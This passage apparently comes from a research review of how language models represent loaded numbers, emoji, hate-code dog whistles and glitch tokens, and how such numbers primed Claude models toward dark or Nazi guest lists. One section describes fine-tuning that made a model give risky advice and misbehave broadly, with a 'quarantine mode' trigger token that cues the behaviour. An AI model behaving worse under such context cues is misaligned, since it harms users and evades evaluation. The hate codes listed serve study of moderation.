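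Size and digits left about a quarter of the variation in the similarity ratings unexplained. Cultural associations could account for some of it. If so, models should rate 13 and 666 as more similar than their sizes and digits predict. Marjieh and colleagues did not test this, although both numbers fall within the range they studied.

### Favourite "random" numbers

Most of the evidence on how models treat particular numbers comes from asking them for a random number. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, made this request 75,600 times across six models, seven languages and three ranges. The most common answers were 3 and 4 for the range 1–5, 5 and 7 for 1–10, and 37, 47 and 73 for 1–100. GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 answered 7 in about 80% of calls for the 1–10 range.

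Counting answers gives only a rough picture of the model's probabilities, and the settings used for drawing answers affect it too. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, therefore computed the probabilities directly:

$$P(n) = \sum_{v} P(v)\, P(\text{stop} \mid v)$$

Here $v$ runs over two spellings of the number $n$, with and without a leading space, and $P(v)$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The last factor is the probability that the model stops there. Without it, the probability of writing 17 would also count toward the answer 1.

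Ansari tested 18 families of open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most families included a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests. For each range, the table shows the number that most often had the highest probability. Most tuned models count twice, once answering freely and once continuing from a prewritten "Answer: ".

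| Range | Tuned models: leading number | Conditions (of 33) | Base models: leading number | Conditions (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 | 30 | 3 | 13 |
| 1–10 | 7 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| 1–20 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 5 |
| 1–30 | 17 | 14 | 17 | 6 |
| 1–100 | 42 | 13 | 50 | 4 |

The leading numbers in the two groups look similar, but the base models hardly prefer theirs. Ansari measured this by the total variation distance from a uniform distribution:

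$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left| P(n) - \tfrac{1}{N} \right|$$

For numbers from 1 to 30, the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely increased after instruction tuning in all 15 model families where Ansari could compare the base and tuned versions. In Gemma-3-4B, it rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum. The base model gave 17 about the same probability as any other number, while the tuned model gave it 99.96%.

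Much of the change comes from tuned models avoiding round numbers and the endpoints of the range. Tuning introduced the avoidance of round numbers. Base models gave multiples of 10 roughly their fair share of the probability, but tuned models gave them 12% of that share in the range up to 20, 6% up to 30 and almost nothing up to 100. Base models already tended to avoid the endpoints, giving the lowest and highest numbers 30 to 60% of the probability of an average number in between, and tuned models practically never chose them. Tuned models also favoured odd numbers, but consistently only in the range up to 100, where they did so in 27 of 33 conditions.

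These results come from one English prompt, and the base models needed a different format with two worked examples. But the format difference doesn't easily explain why tuned models from the same family differ in their most probable number. Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 98%, while Qwen3-1.7B gave 15 a probability of 99% and almost none to 17, its base model's most probable number. Across the 15 families, the probability of 17 rose in ten and fell in five.

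### Where models and people differ

People also tend to pick 7. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka asked passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Across their study and three earlier ones, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people look for an answer that seems spontaneous and rule out the endpoints, the midpoint, even numbers and multiples of 3, which leaves 7.

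Models only partly match this account. They avoid the endpoints and, in the largest range, lean towards odd numbers. But they do not avoid midpoints, since most choose 3 between 1 and 5. People supposedly favour 17 between 1 and 20, but it was the most common choice in only two of Ansari's 33 tuned conditions for that range.

People may avoid round numbers as models do, although Ansari treats this avoidance as a difference between the two because Kubovy and Psotka's account doesn't include it. Coronado-Blázquez cites an informal survey of 200,000 people by the YouTube channel Veritasium in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices between 1 and 100. People in the survey liked numbers containing a 7, such as 37 and 73, whereas tuned models most often favoured 42.

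Models also look much more predictable than people, but the comparison is not quite fair. In a survey, thousands of people answer once each, while these studies prompt the same model repeatedly or compute its probabilities. A person who answered the same question a hundred times, with no memory of earlier answers, might be just as repetitive.

### Why a favourite is weak evidence of a connotation

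Models may favour 7 because it is considered lucky, or because it remains after ruling out the numbers that don't seem random. The number 13 is a better test, because it is odd, not round and widely considered unlucky in the West. In the range 1 to 20, it was the second most common favourite among tuned models, and the top choice in 8 of the 33 conditions. If models avoid unlucky numbers, the effect is too weak to show here.

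The differences within the Qwen3 family also count against connotations as an explanation. The two models presumably learned from similar text and should have picked up similar associations for 15 and 17, yet they have opposite preferences.

The number 42 is the best candidate for a cultural effect. In Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, it is the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything. When Coronado-Blázquez asked DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, for a random number, it often mentioned 42 or 73 as a well-known choice. This associates 42 with picking numbers but doesn't give it a good or bad connotation. The model's final answer often differed from the number it had chosen in its reasoning.

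Models' preferences for numbers also depend on the task. In *CBEval* (2024), models that graded 1,000 student essays on a scale from 1 to 100 favoured multiples of 5. Tuned models avoid these multiples when they choose numbers at random, so the preference probably doesn't come from a fixed bias towards certain numbers.

*When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) identifies a single neuron in Qwen3-4B that affects how often the model chooses 17. When Huang and Liu set its activation to zero and asked for a number between 1 and 40, the share of 17s rose from 2% to 77%. For one prompt with a range of 1 to 30, they increased the activation just before the answer, and the model switched from 17 to 15. Qwen3 writes each digit as a separate token, so both answers begin with the token 1, and the edit changed the next token from 7 to 5.

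The switch is weak evidence about why the model prefers 17. Huang and Liu picked that prompt because, of the 18 they had tested, it was the only one where an edit changed the most likely answer. The two numbers were already fairly close there before the edit, at about 60% for 17 and 40% for 15. In most of the other prompts, 17 led by much more. The neuron's natural activation also explained little of how the choice varied with the wording of the request. Huang and Liu do not establish where the preference comes from.

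### Lucky and unlucky numbers in different languages

Numbers mean different things in different cultures. "Four" sounds like "death" in Mandarin and in one of its Japanese readings, so some buildings in East Asia have no fourth floor. Western buildings are more likely to leave out the thirteenth. In China, 8 is considered lucky, as is 7 in many Western countries. If models have learned these associations, the language of the prompt might determine which ones affect their output.

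Coronado-Blázquez's study comes closest to testing this, because it used the same request in Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. The language made a clear difference. When asked for a number between 1 and 10 at the highest temperature, the setting that makes answers most varied, Gemini 2.0 chose 7 in every English call, but in only 57% of French, 54% of Spanish and 34% of Japanese calls.

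However, the differences don't follow the local lucky numbers. Llama 3.1 answered 8 most often in Chinese, but also in Russian, where 8 has no similar reputation for luck. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese developer, most often answered 5 in Chinese.

The study also can't show whether models avoid unlucky numbers. Most of the models never chose a number below 20 in the range from 1 to 100, so the absence of 13 isn't evidence of superstition. None of the ranges included 666. A better test would be to ask the models for a floor number, a telephone number or a wedding date in each language, because people care about luck in those situations.

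Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, directly asked models to evaluate the claim that 8 and other lucky numbers bring wealth and prosperity. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters all called it a superstition or said it lacked evidence. Three of the Qwen models also explained that 8 sounds like a Chinese word for prosperity or wealth.

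So these models have learned about the connotation of 8 and can describe it, but that doesn't mean they treat 8 more favourably when it appears in an address or a spreadsheet. A person can likewise know that 13 is considered unlucky and still book seat 13 without hesitating.

### An internal axis for judgements

The claim about the number 8 comes from a larger study of whether models use one internal direction for different kinds of judgement. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B value statements, such as that abortion should be legal, and asked whether it supported them. They took the vector at the last token of each prompt and found the direction along which these vectors varied most. In layer 28, this direction explained 26% of the variation, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's answer.

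Steering along the same direction also changed whether the model called a news headline positive or negative. It made the model more likely to choose "correct" over "incorrect", but had no clear effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". The positions of true and false statements along this direction correlated with their positions along a separate direction for truth, at 0.995 for claims about alphabetical order and 0.988 for sums. Lu and colleagues call the steering direction the valence-assent axis, because it reflects both whether something is good and whether the model agrees with it. They found similar axes in seven other models.

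The sums don't show whether the model associates their numerals with anything good or bad. The axis separates "1 + 2 = 3" from "1 + 2 = 4" because the first is true and the second is false. A true sum containing 4 lies on the true side, even if 4 is considered unlucky.

Lu and colleagues also steered models on a claim about lucky numbers. When they steered Qwen2.5-14B strongly towards agreement, it wrote that 8 "indeed brings wealth and prosperity". When they steered Llama-3.1-8B strongly towards disagreement, it wrote that 8 is unlucky in China because it sounds like "death", which is the reason people avoid 4. Steering would probably have much the same effect on a claim about horoscopes, since it also shifted the models' stance on many other claims.

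The axis therefore bears on sentences about numbers but not, so far, on numerals themselves. Lu and colleagues measured single words by asking the model whether words such as "gain" and "loss" were positive or negative, but their list contained no numerals. 666 and 888 could easily be added, but the vector would still come from the end of a prompt that asks for a judgement, so it might reflect the model's answer rather than an association that is present whenever the number appears.

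### Measuring the valence of a numeral

No published experiment appears to have directly measured whether the vector for 666, 13 or 888 leans towards good or bad. Researchers have studied how numbers such as 666 affect what a model writes, but a change in the text doesn't show what the numeral's vector contains.

The necessary tools already exist. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), researchers average two groups of emotion vectors and take the difference as a direction for valence, meaning how positive or negative something is. They then compare it with a direction for positive and negative sentiment in ordinary text. A researcher could build such a direction $v$ from words and sentences without any numbers, scale it to length one, and use it to score a numeral $n$:

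$$s(n) = \text{mean}_{c}\; x_{n,c} \cdot v$$

Here $x_{n,c}$ is the residual stream at the numeral's last token in a neutral context $c$, such as "Her locker number is 666". Only context before the numeral can affect this vector.

Testing a single layer would not be enough to detect the connotations of numbers. According to *Negative Before Positive* (2026), models process negative valence mostly in early layers and positive valence in middle to late ones. A test in a late layer could therefore detect the association of 888 with good luck but miss the negative associations of 666.

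The experiment should also score every numeral for both valence and morality, because something can be unpleasant without being immoral. One direction would not be enough to capture both. The number 13 suggests bad luck but no wrongdoing, whereas 1488 is a neo-Nazi slogan. *Value Entanglement* (2026) examines how some models mix up moral goodness with other kinds of goodness, such as grammatical correctness and economic value. Across 30 combinations of model and test set, these other judgements had an average correlation of 0.48 with moral value, but only 0.28 with how pleasant the content was.

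*Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026) lists 7, 108, 777 and 888 as positive, 666 as a symbol of evil, and others, such as 137 and 1729, as memorable but without dark meaning. The memorable numbers are useful for comparison, since a number might stand out inside a model simply because it is famous.

Each loaded number also needs a set of ordinary numbers for comparison. The result is then the difference between its score and their average. For 666, the comparisons could look like this:

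| Alternative explanation | Comparison for 666 |
|---|---|
| Size or shared digits | 665, 667, 656 and 566 |
| Repeated digits | 222 and 333 |
| Frequency in the training text | Ordinary numbers that appear about as often |
| Number of tokens | Only numbers that the tokenizer splits in the same way |

Frequency is the hardest to control. People probably write 666 more often than 667 because of what it means, so nearby numbers are poor matches for it. With the OLMo models, whose developers publish the training data, researchers could at least count how often each number appears. To control for token count, they could use models like those in Marjieh and colleagues' study, where every number up to 999 is a single token. They could then repeat the test in Qwen3, which splits 666 into three tokens.

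Comparing languages would remove several of these problems at once. If 4 is worse than 13 in Chinese, but 13 is worse than 4 in English, the following difference should be negative:

$$D = [s_{\text{zh}}(4) - s_{\text{zh}}(13)] - [s_{\text{en}}(4) - s_{\text{en}}(13)]$$

Suppose that 4 scores −0.5 and 13 scores 0.1 in Chinese contexts, while 4 scores 0.2 and 13 scores −0.3 in English ones. The score for 4 minus the score for 13 is then −0.6 in Chinese and 0.5 in English, so $D = -0.6 - 0.5 = -1.1$. Each number has the same size, digits and tokens in both languages, so these properties alone should give a $D$ near zero. However, how often people write each number can still differ between languages and affect $D$, and the contexts would have to be careful translations of each other.

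As with any probe, a clear difference in scores would not show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers could give 667 the valence of 666 and leave the rest of its vector unchanged:

$$x_{667} \leftarrow x_{667} + \big((x_{666} - x_{667}) \cdot v\big)\, v$$

Researchers could then have the model continue a sentence about a hotel room with that number and check whether the guest's reaction becomes more negative. Moving the vector equally far in random directions would show whether any change of that size has the same effect. Copying the whole vector for 666 would be less informative, because it would also copy information about the digits, and the model might continue the sentence as if the prompt contained 666.

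The experiment would still be limited because only a few dozen numbers have a strong, widely known connotation. Running thousands of prompts would make the score for each number more precise, but it wouldn't add any new numbers. Researchers would therefore have to treat each number, rather than each prompt, as one observation. A result that depended on 666 alone would be weak evidence about numbers in general.

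## Emoji, coded symbols and rare tokens

Many emoji have connotations as strong as that of 666, though few other numbers do. People use emoji largely to express feelings, so models see plenty of examples of what a heart or an angry face goes with. Hate codes and dog whistles are harder for models to learn, because much of the text that contains the same words is innocent. Some tokens are so rare in the training data that a model learns almost nothing about them, though it may still write disturbing text when given one.

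### Emoji across languages and topics

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media*, studied more than 100 million posts about stocks and cryptocurrencies from StockTwits, a social network for investors, and Twitter. The Twitter posts were in English, Spanish, Japanese or Turkish. Communities used emoji in quite different proportions. The total variation distance, which Ansari used for random numbers, was 0.26 between stock and cryptocurrency posts. It was 0.50 between English and Japanese tweets, which means that half of the emoji use in one language would have to change to match the other.

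The feelings that went with each emoji varied much less. Weighted by frequency, only 1 to 8% of emoji were mostly positive in one community and mostly negative in another.

Mahrous and Di Pietro then trained sentiment classifiers on English tweets and tested them on the other languages without retraining. The transfer gap is the resulting loss of accuracy. Here are the gaps for a simple classifier based on word counts and for XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model:

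| Classifier | Input | Accuracy in English | Loss in Spanish | Loss in Japanese | Loss in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Emoji only | 79% | 8 points | 6 points | 7 points |
| Word counts | Text only | 85% | 19 points | 25 points | 20 points |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Emoji only | 77% | 6 points | 3 points | 4 points |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Text only | 87% | 3 points | 4 points | 10 points |

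A classifier with a smaller gap can still be less accurate. In Japanese, the word-count classifier was right 73% of the time with emoji but 60% with text, because the Japanese words weren't in its training data. XLM-RoBERTa, whose pretraining data included Japanese, did better with text (83%) than with emoji (74%). In the three other languages, adding emoji to the text raised XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy by 3 to 5 points.

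The sentiment labels are a weakness. StockTwits users mark their own posts as optimistic or pessimistic, but GPT-5 labelled the tweets, and people checked only 2,700 of them. If GPT-5 relied on the emoji when it could not reliably classify a Turkish sentence from its words, the sentiment of emoji would look more consistent across languages than it is.

In the same study, Mahrous and Di Pietro also ran all the posts with a given emoji through XLM-RoBERTa and averaged the model's internal representations into one vector for each emoji in each community. They then rotated one community's vectors to fit another's as closely as possible. Across languages, the two vectors for the same emoji had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.97. But an emoji's nearest neighbour in the other language was the same emoji only 4 to 9% of the time, compared with 77% between posts about stocks and posts about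 cryptocurrencies.

The second measure is more informative because even mismatched pairs will have a high cosine similarity if all emoji vectors point in roughly the same direction. The model seems to keep the broad arrangement of emoji across languages but not the exact position of each one. These vectors also reflect the words around an emoji, so they can't show how much the emoji itself contributes.

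Feeling is only one part of what an emoji conveys. James, Christofilogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Sentiment Score*, measured how closely 62 emoji are tied to particular topics in 16,575 English tweets. They deleted the emoji, turned the remaining text into vectors and computed a score for each emoji $e$:

$$\Delta_e = W_e - B_e$$

$W_e$ is the average cosine similarity between tweets that originally contained the same emoji, and $B_e$ is the average similarity between those tweets and random other tweets. The collision symbol scored highest, at 0.237. The face with tears of joy scored 0.011 and the angry face scored −0.003, so people use these two faces in tweets about almost any topic.

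James and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of emoji and concluded that emoji tied to a topic evoke more mixed feelings, but their evidence is doubtful. Their main measure of mixed feelings is the variance of the shares of negative, neutral and positive ratings, which correlated with $\Delta_e$ at 0.36. Taken literally, that variance is zero when the ratings split evenly three ways and highest when everyone agrees, so the correlation would support the opposite conclusion. A second measure, the number of emotions an emoji strongly evokes, correlated at 0.51, but an emoji can evoke several emotions without people disagreeing about it. Both correlations are also modest enough that a single good–bad score would miss much of what an emoji conveys.

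### Can models recognise coded language?

A dog whistle is an expression with an ordinary meaning for most people and a second one for insiders. "Cosmopolitan" can mean "Jewish" to antisemites, who also put triple parentheses around names to mark people as Jewish. The number 88 works similarly.

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) tested GPT-3 on a glossary of 340 dog whistles. Some prompts defined "dog whistle", and some asked what the expression "secretly" means. With neither cue, GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers. Adding "secretly" raised this to 29.6%, adding the definition raised it to 43.7%, and adding both raised it to 54.3%. At least one answer was right for 80% of the dog whistles, so GPT-3 had learned many hidden meanings that it usually left out of its answers.

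GPT-3 did worse when it had to come up with dog whistles itself. Across many prompts, it listed 45% of the glossary. It produced 69% of the formal expressions that politicians use but only 13% of the informal ones from the internet. The only symbol it produced from the glossary was the triple parentheses.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 a few real messages. One contained "did you see Kyle?", in which "see Kyle" sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil". GPT-4 correctly identified the message as covertly white supremacist, but it missed the phrase and gave a false explanation. A model can therefore classify a message correctly from the rest of its text without decoding the phrase.

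Testing this properly requires examples of the same words in both coded and ordinary senses. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), Kruk, Marchini and colleagues used language models to separate the two, and collected 16,550 coded examples. First names can be ambiguous too. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) describes extremist platforms where "abdul" appears both as an ordinary name and as a slur for Muslims.

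de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, tested open models on the vocabulary of two forums: Stormfront, which is white supremacist, and Incels, which is misogynistic. Experts in the rhetoric of these groups decided which words were in-group language. The models' scores combine precision $P$, the share of flagged words that really are in-group language, with recall $R$, the share of in-group words that the model flags:

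$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, reached 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. Many Incels terms are easy to spot because they share pieces such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without those terms, the best Incels score was 71.0%.

de Kock and colleagues also asked Llama-3.3 to define the words. For Incels, 44.7% of its definitions were correct when the prompt contained only the word and an explanation of in-group language, and 90.3% when the prompt also contained full instructions and ten posts using the word. The best result for Stormfront was 73.5%. The researchers suspect that Stormfront's language is harder because it uses more acronyms and symbols. Context would not reveal what KLASP, a Ku Klux Klan acronym, stands for.

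*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a broader kind of coded language: the euphemisms, misspellings and emoji that people use to get past moderation. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 had to judge whether each of 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky contained such language, and 44.8% did. With four worked examples in the prompt, the models classified 79 to 82% of the posts correctly. Adding a description of 11 ways to disguise meaning raised this to 83 to 84%.

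The models were worse at finding the coded words themselves. The description raised the share of coded passages they found from 48% to 62% for GPT-5.4, from 62% to 66% for Claude and from 53% to 59% for DeepSeek. A method that compared word2vec vectors with those of known coded terms classified only 51.5% of posts correctly, fewer than if it had labelled every post innocent. One would expect this if a single vector blends a word's coded and ordinary senses.

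Models also differ in which mistakes they make. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), which tested models on coded wording in Chinese reviews, found that Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest recall, Qwen2.5-7B the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the best balance of the two.

These overall scores combine many kinds of code, so they can't settle how well current models recognise 88 or 1488 in particular.

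### Why a model can know a code and still miss it

One reason is that the innocent reading is usually right. How strongly a reader should suspect a code depends on how common the coded use is and how well the rest of the text fits it:

$$\frac{P(\text{code} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{innocent} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{code})}{P(\text{innocent})} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{code})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{innocent})}$$

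Suppose that 1% of all uses of 88 are hate code, and that the surrounding text is 20 times as likely to accompany the hate code as an innocent use. The odds of hate code are then $\frac{1}{99} \times 20 \approx 0.2$, or a probability of about 17%. A model that outputs only the most likely reading would label this use innocent, even if it had learned the code perfectly, but a moderator would probably want to know about a 17% chance of hate code.

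Asking what 88 "secretly" means raises the starting odds of the coded meaning. If the question makes that meaning as likely as the innocent one, the same text raises its probability to 95%. This may be why the cues helped GPT-3 so much. It also means that a test that asks about a code by name will overestimate how often a model notices the code unprompted.

Context can also mislead a model. The term "apache" refers to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts that de Kock and colleagues supplied for it were about helicopters. For other terms, the model sometimes gave a worse definition with one example than with none, because it fitted its answer to that one use. Developers often remove toxic text from training data, which may leave a model with few examples of how extremists use a code.

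None of these tests examined the models' internals, so they can't show where the failure occurs. Comparing a model's answers with the output of a probe for hateful uses of 88 could show whether the model encoded the hateful meaning but didn't use it in its answers.

### Glitch tokens

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that certain tokens, which people began calling glitch tokens, made GPT-3 models behave strangely. A model asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, might answer with an unrelated word such as "distribute". Other tokens led to evasions or insults.

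The most notorious was " petertodd" (with a leading space), which matches the username of a Bitcoin developer. Watkins reported that GPT-3 models often responded to it with sinister text about antagonists and tyranny. Some readers wondered whether the model had learned a dark meaning for the token.

A more ordinary explanation is that developers usually build the tokenizer from a separate, smaller collection of text than the one they train the model on. A username that is frequent in the first collection gets its own token but may hardly appear in the second. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a way to find such under-trained tokens from a model's weights.

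Their method uses the fact that training leaves a recognisable mark on tokens that never occur. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the output vector $u_w$ of every token $w$ like this:

$$u_w \leftarrow u_w - \eta\,(p_w - y_w)\,x$$

Here $x$ is the final residual stream, $p_w$ is the probability the model gave to $w$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $y_w$ is 1 if $w$ was the correct next token and 0 otherwise. If $w$ is never correct, every step pushes its vector away from $x$, so all unseen tokens drift in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the output vectors of tokens known to be unused and look for other tokens whose vectors point the same way.

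In the many models that have a separate table of input embeddings, an unusually short embedding is an even simpler clue that a token was missing from the training data. If a token never appears in the input, training either leaves its embedding near its small starting value or gradually shrinks it towards zero.

Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens in each model, using repetitive prompts that would lead the model to produce almost any normal token. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. As a check, they tested all 49,575 tokens in OLMo and found 191 under-trained tokens, 175 of which the 2% shortcut had found.

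The number of under-trained tokens depends on how well the tokenizer matches the training data. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer was trained on the same dataset as the model, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens, while OLMo, which uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer with different training data, had 178. GPT-2 XL had 67, and GPT-J, which shares its tokenizer, had 200. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

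The problem is widespread. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) analysed 7,895 glitch tokens. Researchers are still working on repairs, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting these tokens differently, without changing the model's weights.

### Why sinister output is weak evidence

A model given a nearly untrained token has to work from a vector it never learned to interpret. The output then depends on where that vector lies, how later layers process it and what else is in the prompt. Much of the drama in an answer may come from a request for a story or a poem. People are also more likely to remember and share a menacing answer than a dull one, so the famous examples may not be typical.

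This doesn't rule out a learned connotation for " petertodd". Even if the token was rare in the training data, a few hostile forum threads could have given it one. The output isn't evidence about the person with that username. Testing for a real association would take several comparisons. Researchers could check whether other under-trained tokens, or random vectors of the same length, produce equally dark text. They could also split " petertodd" into ordinary pieces such as "peter" and "todd". If the model had learned something about the name from text, some of the association should remain after the split. If the dark text disappears, it probably came from the token's poorly trained embedding.

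### Tokens with an invented meaning

Researchers can also add a new token and teach the model what it means. Since nobody has used the token before, the researchers control almost everything the model learns about it.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried this as a safety measure in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. Fine-tuning a model on harmful advice can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. To limit this effect, they gave Nemotron 3 Super, a base model with 120 billion parameters, a new token whose name includes "quarantine". They trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave only in quarantine mode, along with an equal amount of ordinary text. They then fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice with the token in the system prompt (the standing instruction at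 the start of a conversation), and tested it without the token.

Without the documents about the invented meaning, a model fine-tuned with the same prompts gave risky advice in 49% of cases and misbehaved in 41% of cases on six broader tests. With the documents, these figures fell to 21% and 17%. Harmless habits from the same fine-tuning, such as answering in German, still carried over to ordinary conversations.

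But some of the benefit had little to do with what the token meant. O'Brien and colleagues trained other models on documents in which quarantine mode made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing. On average, these documents reduced misbehaviour on the broader tests by 13 percentage points, compared with 20 for the documents about unsafe behaviour. For risky advice, the reductions were 9 and 32 points. Telling the model during fine-tuning that it deliberately gives harmful advice, a method called inoculation prompting, worked at least as well as the new token.

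The association also spread to ordinary words. O'Brien and colleagues left out the new token and told the model that it was in some other mode:

| Mode in the system prompt | Risky advice | Broader misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

Before the harmful fine-tuning, each of the four prompts gave a rate of 0% or 2%. The word "quarantine" resembles the token's name, but "sandbox" and "simulation" are related to it only in meaning. Part of the increase could come from the phrase "in … mode", which the prompt without a mode lacked. A neutral phrase such as "holiday mode" would have been a useful comparison.

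Training on 1.8 billion tokens of documents instead of 300 million didn't make the boundary firmer, and the rates without any cue rose to 38% and 26%. The method was also ineffective in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter one.

In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for dangerous advice instead of showing it examples. The trained model often still behaved badly when told that it was *not* in quarantine mode, so the token's presence could matter more than the meaning of the sentence containing it. This effect varied widely between training runs.

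## What loaded numbers do in a prompt and in fine-tuning

Numbers like 666 already have a meaning, unlike the quarantine token, which meant nothing until O'Brien and colleagues gave it one. Putting these numbers in a prompt can affect a model's answer without changing its weights. Fine-tuning on them does change the weights, so it could affect later conversations that contain no numbers.

### Five numbers before a dinner party

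In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Marcin Abram tested how numbers in a prompt affect a model's answer. The prompt starts with five examples in which a user asks the assistant to think about a number and the assistant names one. The user then asks the assistant to pick 20 historical or fictional figures for a special dinner party. The numbers are irrelevant to this request, so any effect of the examples on the guest list must come from what they suggest or from their format.

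Abram compared ten conditions:

| Condition | The assistant's five earlier answers |
|---|---|
| Empty | None |
| Neutral | 284, 371, 517, 742, 853 |
| Nonsense | blarn, trivok, snem, plor, draset |
| Memorable | 42, 137, 1066, 1618, 1729 |
| Lucky or spiritual | 7, 108, 777, 888, 1001 |
| Taboo | 13, 23, 69, 420, 666 |
| Danger and crime | 112, 187, 911, 999, 5150 |
| Extremist | 14, 18, 88, 1312, 1488 |
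| Science fiction and literature | 451, 1984, 2001, 9000, 802701 |
| Mixed | 108, 420, 517, 911, 1488 |

Some of these codes are obscure. In California, 187 is the penal code section on murder and 5150 is the code for an involuntary psychiatric hold. The number 18 stands for Adolf Hitler's initials, and 1312 stands for ACAB, an anti-police slogan, so the extremist set isn't purely neo-Nazi.

Abram ran each condition 100 times, shuffling the order of the examples, on three models from Anthropic: the small Claude Haiku 4.5, the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 and the more capable Opus 4.6. A program extracted the guests' names and sorted them into categories, five of which counted as dark: Nazi, authoritarian, dark historical, dark fictional and "dark-adjacent". The main measure was the average number of dark guests per list, compared with the average for the empty prompt.

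Haiku's guest lists contained much the same mix of scientists, artists, activists and fictional heroes whichever numbers came first. Sonnet's lists became darker in every condition that included examples, and after the extremist numbers a few of them consisted entirely of Nazi leaders. Opus also chose more authoritarian and morally complex figures after some of the loaded sets, but its shift was two to four times smaller than Sonnet's and it never produced a list of Nazi leaders. After the nonsense strings, Sonnet answered with more nonsense instead of a dinner party list in about 40% of runs.

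### What the fair comparison is

Since lucky numbers also darkened Sonnet's lists, a bad connotation can't be the only cause. Adding any five examples changes the prompt, and the comparison with an empty prompt includes that change. If $\mu_c$ is the average number of dark guests in condition $c$, the shift has two parts:

$$\mu_c - \mu_{\text{empty}} = (\mu_{\text{neutral}} - \mu_{\text{empty}}) + (\mu_c - \mu_{\text{neutral}})$$

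Five loaded numbers in a prompt can affect a model's answers both because the prompt contains numbers at all and because of which numbers they are. Comparing them with five neutral numbers isolates the second effect. As an invented example, suppose Sonnet invites an average of 1.0 dark guests after an empty prompt, 1.8 after neutral numbers, 1.9 after lucky numbers and 4.0 after extremist numbers. Lucky numbers add 0.9 dark guests compared with the empty prompt, but neutral numbers already add 0.8, so only 0.1 can be attributed to the lucky numbers in particular. Extremist numbers add 2.2 compared with neutral numbers.

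Abram separates an effect of format from an effect of meaning, but measures both from the empty prompt. This also affects how to interpret the mixed condition. Abram concludes that 911 and 1488 outweighed the moderating influence of a positive number such as 108. But the positive numbers didn't make the lists any lighter when they appeared on their own, so they may not have had a moderating influence at all.

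The lists of Nazi leaders are harder to attribute to format. Four of the five extremist numbers refer to Hitler or to a white supremacist slogan, and Abram reports such lists only after that set. These lists are the study's best evidence that a number's connotation can carry over to an unrelated answer. However, there were only a few of them, and each condition used a single set of five numbers. Running the same set 100 times shows how Sonnet responds to those five numbers, but it would take several different sets to show how it responds to extremist codes in general.

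The count of dark guests is also a rough measure, because it gives a merely dark-adjacent figure the same weight as a Nazi. Some numbers could suggest a guest directly. For example, 9000 might lead the model to choose HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, without making the model more inclined towards evil.

### Does cultural knowledge explain the difference between models?

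Abram argues that Haiku was immune because it lacks the rich cultural associations of the larger models. The experiment can't establish this, because the three models probably differ in training data, safety training and how closely they imitate examples, as well as in what they know. Opus is more capable than Sonnet but shifted less, so the effect doesn't simply grow with capability. Abram suggests that Opus may have recognised the numbers as irrelevant, or that stronger safeguards may have prevented the worst answers.

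A simple first check would be to ask Haiku what 1488 means. If it answers correctly, a lack of knowledge about the code can't explain its steady guest lists, although it might still associate the number less strongly with Nazi leaders. Running the same experiment on open models would let researchers check whether the association is present inside a model even when it doesn't affect the output.

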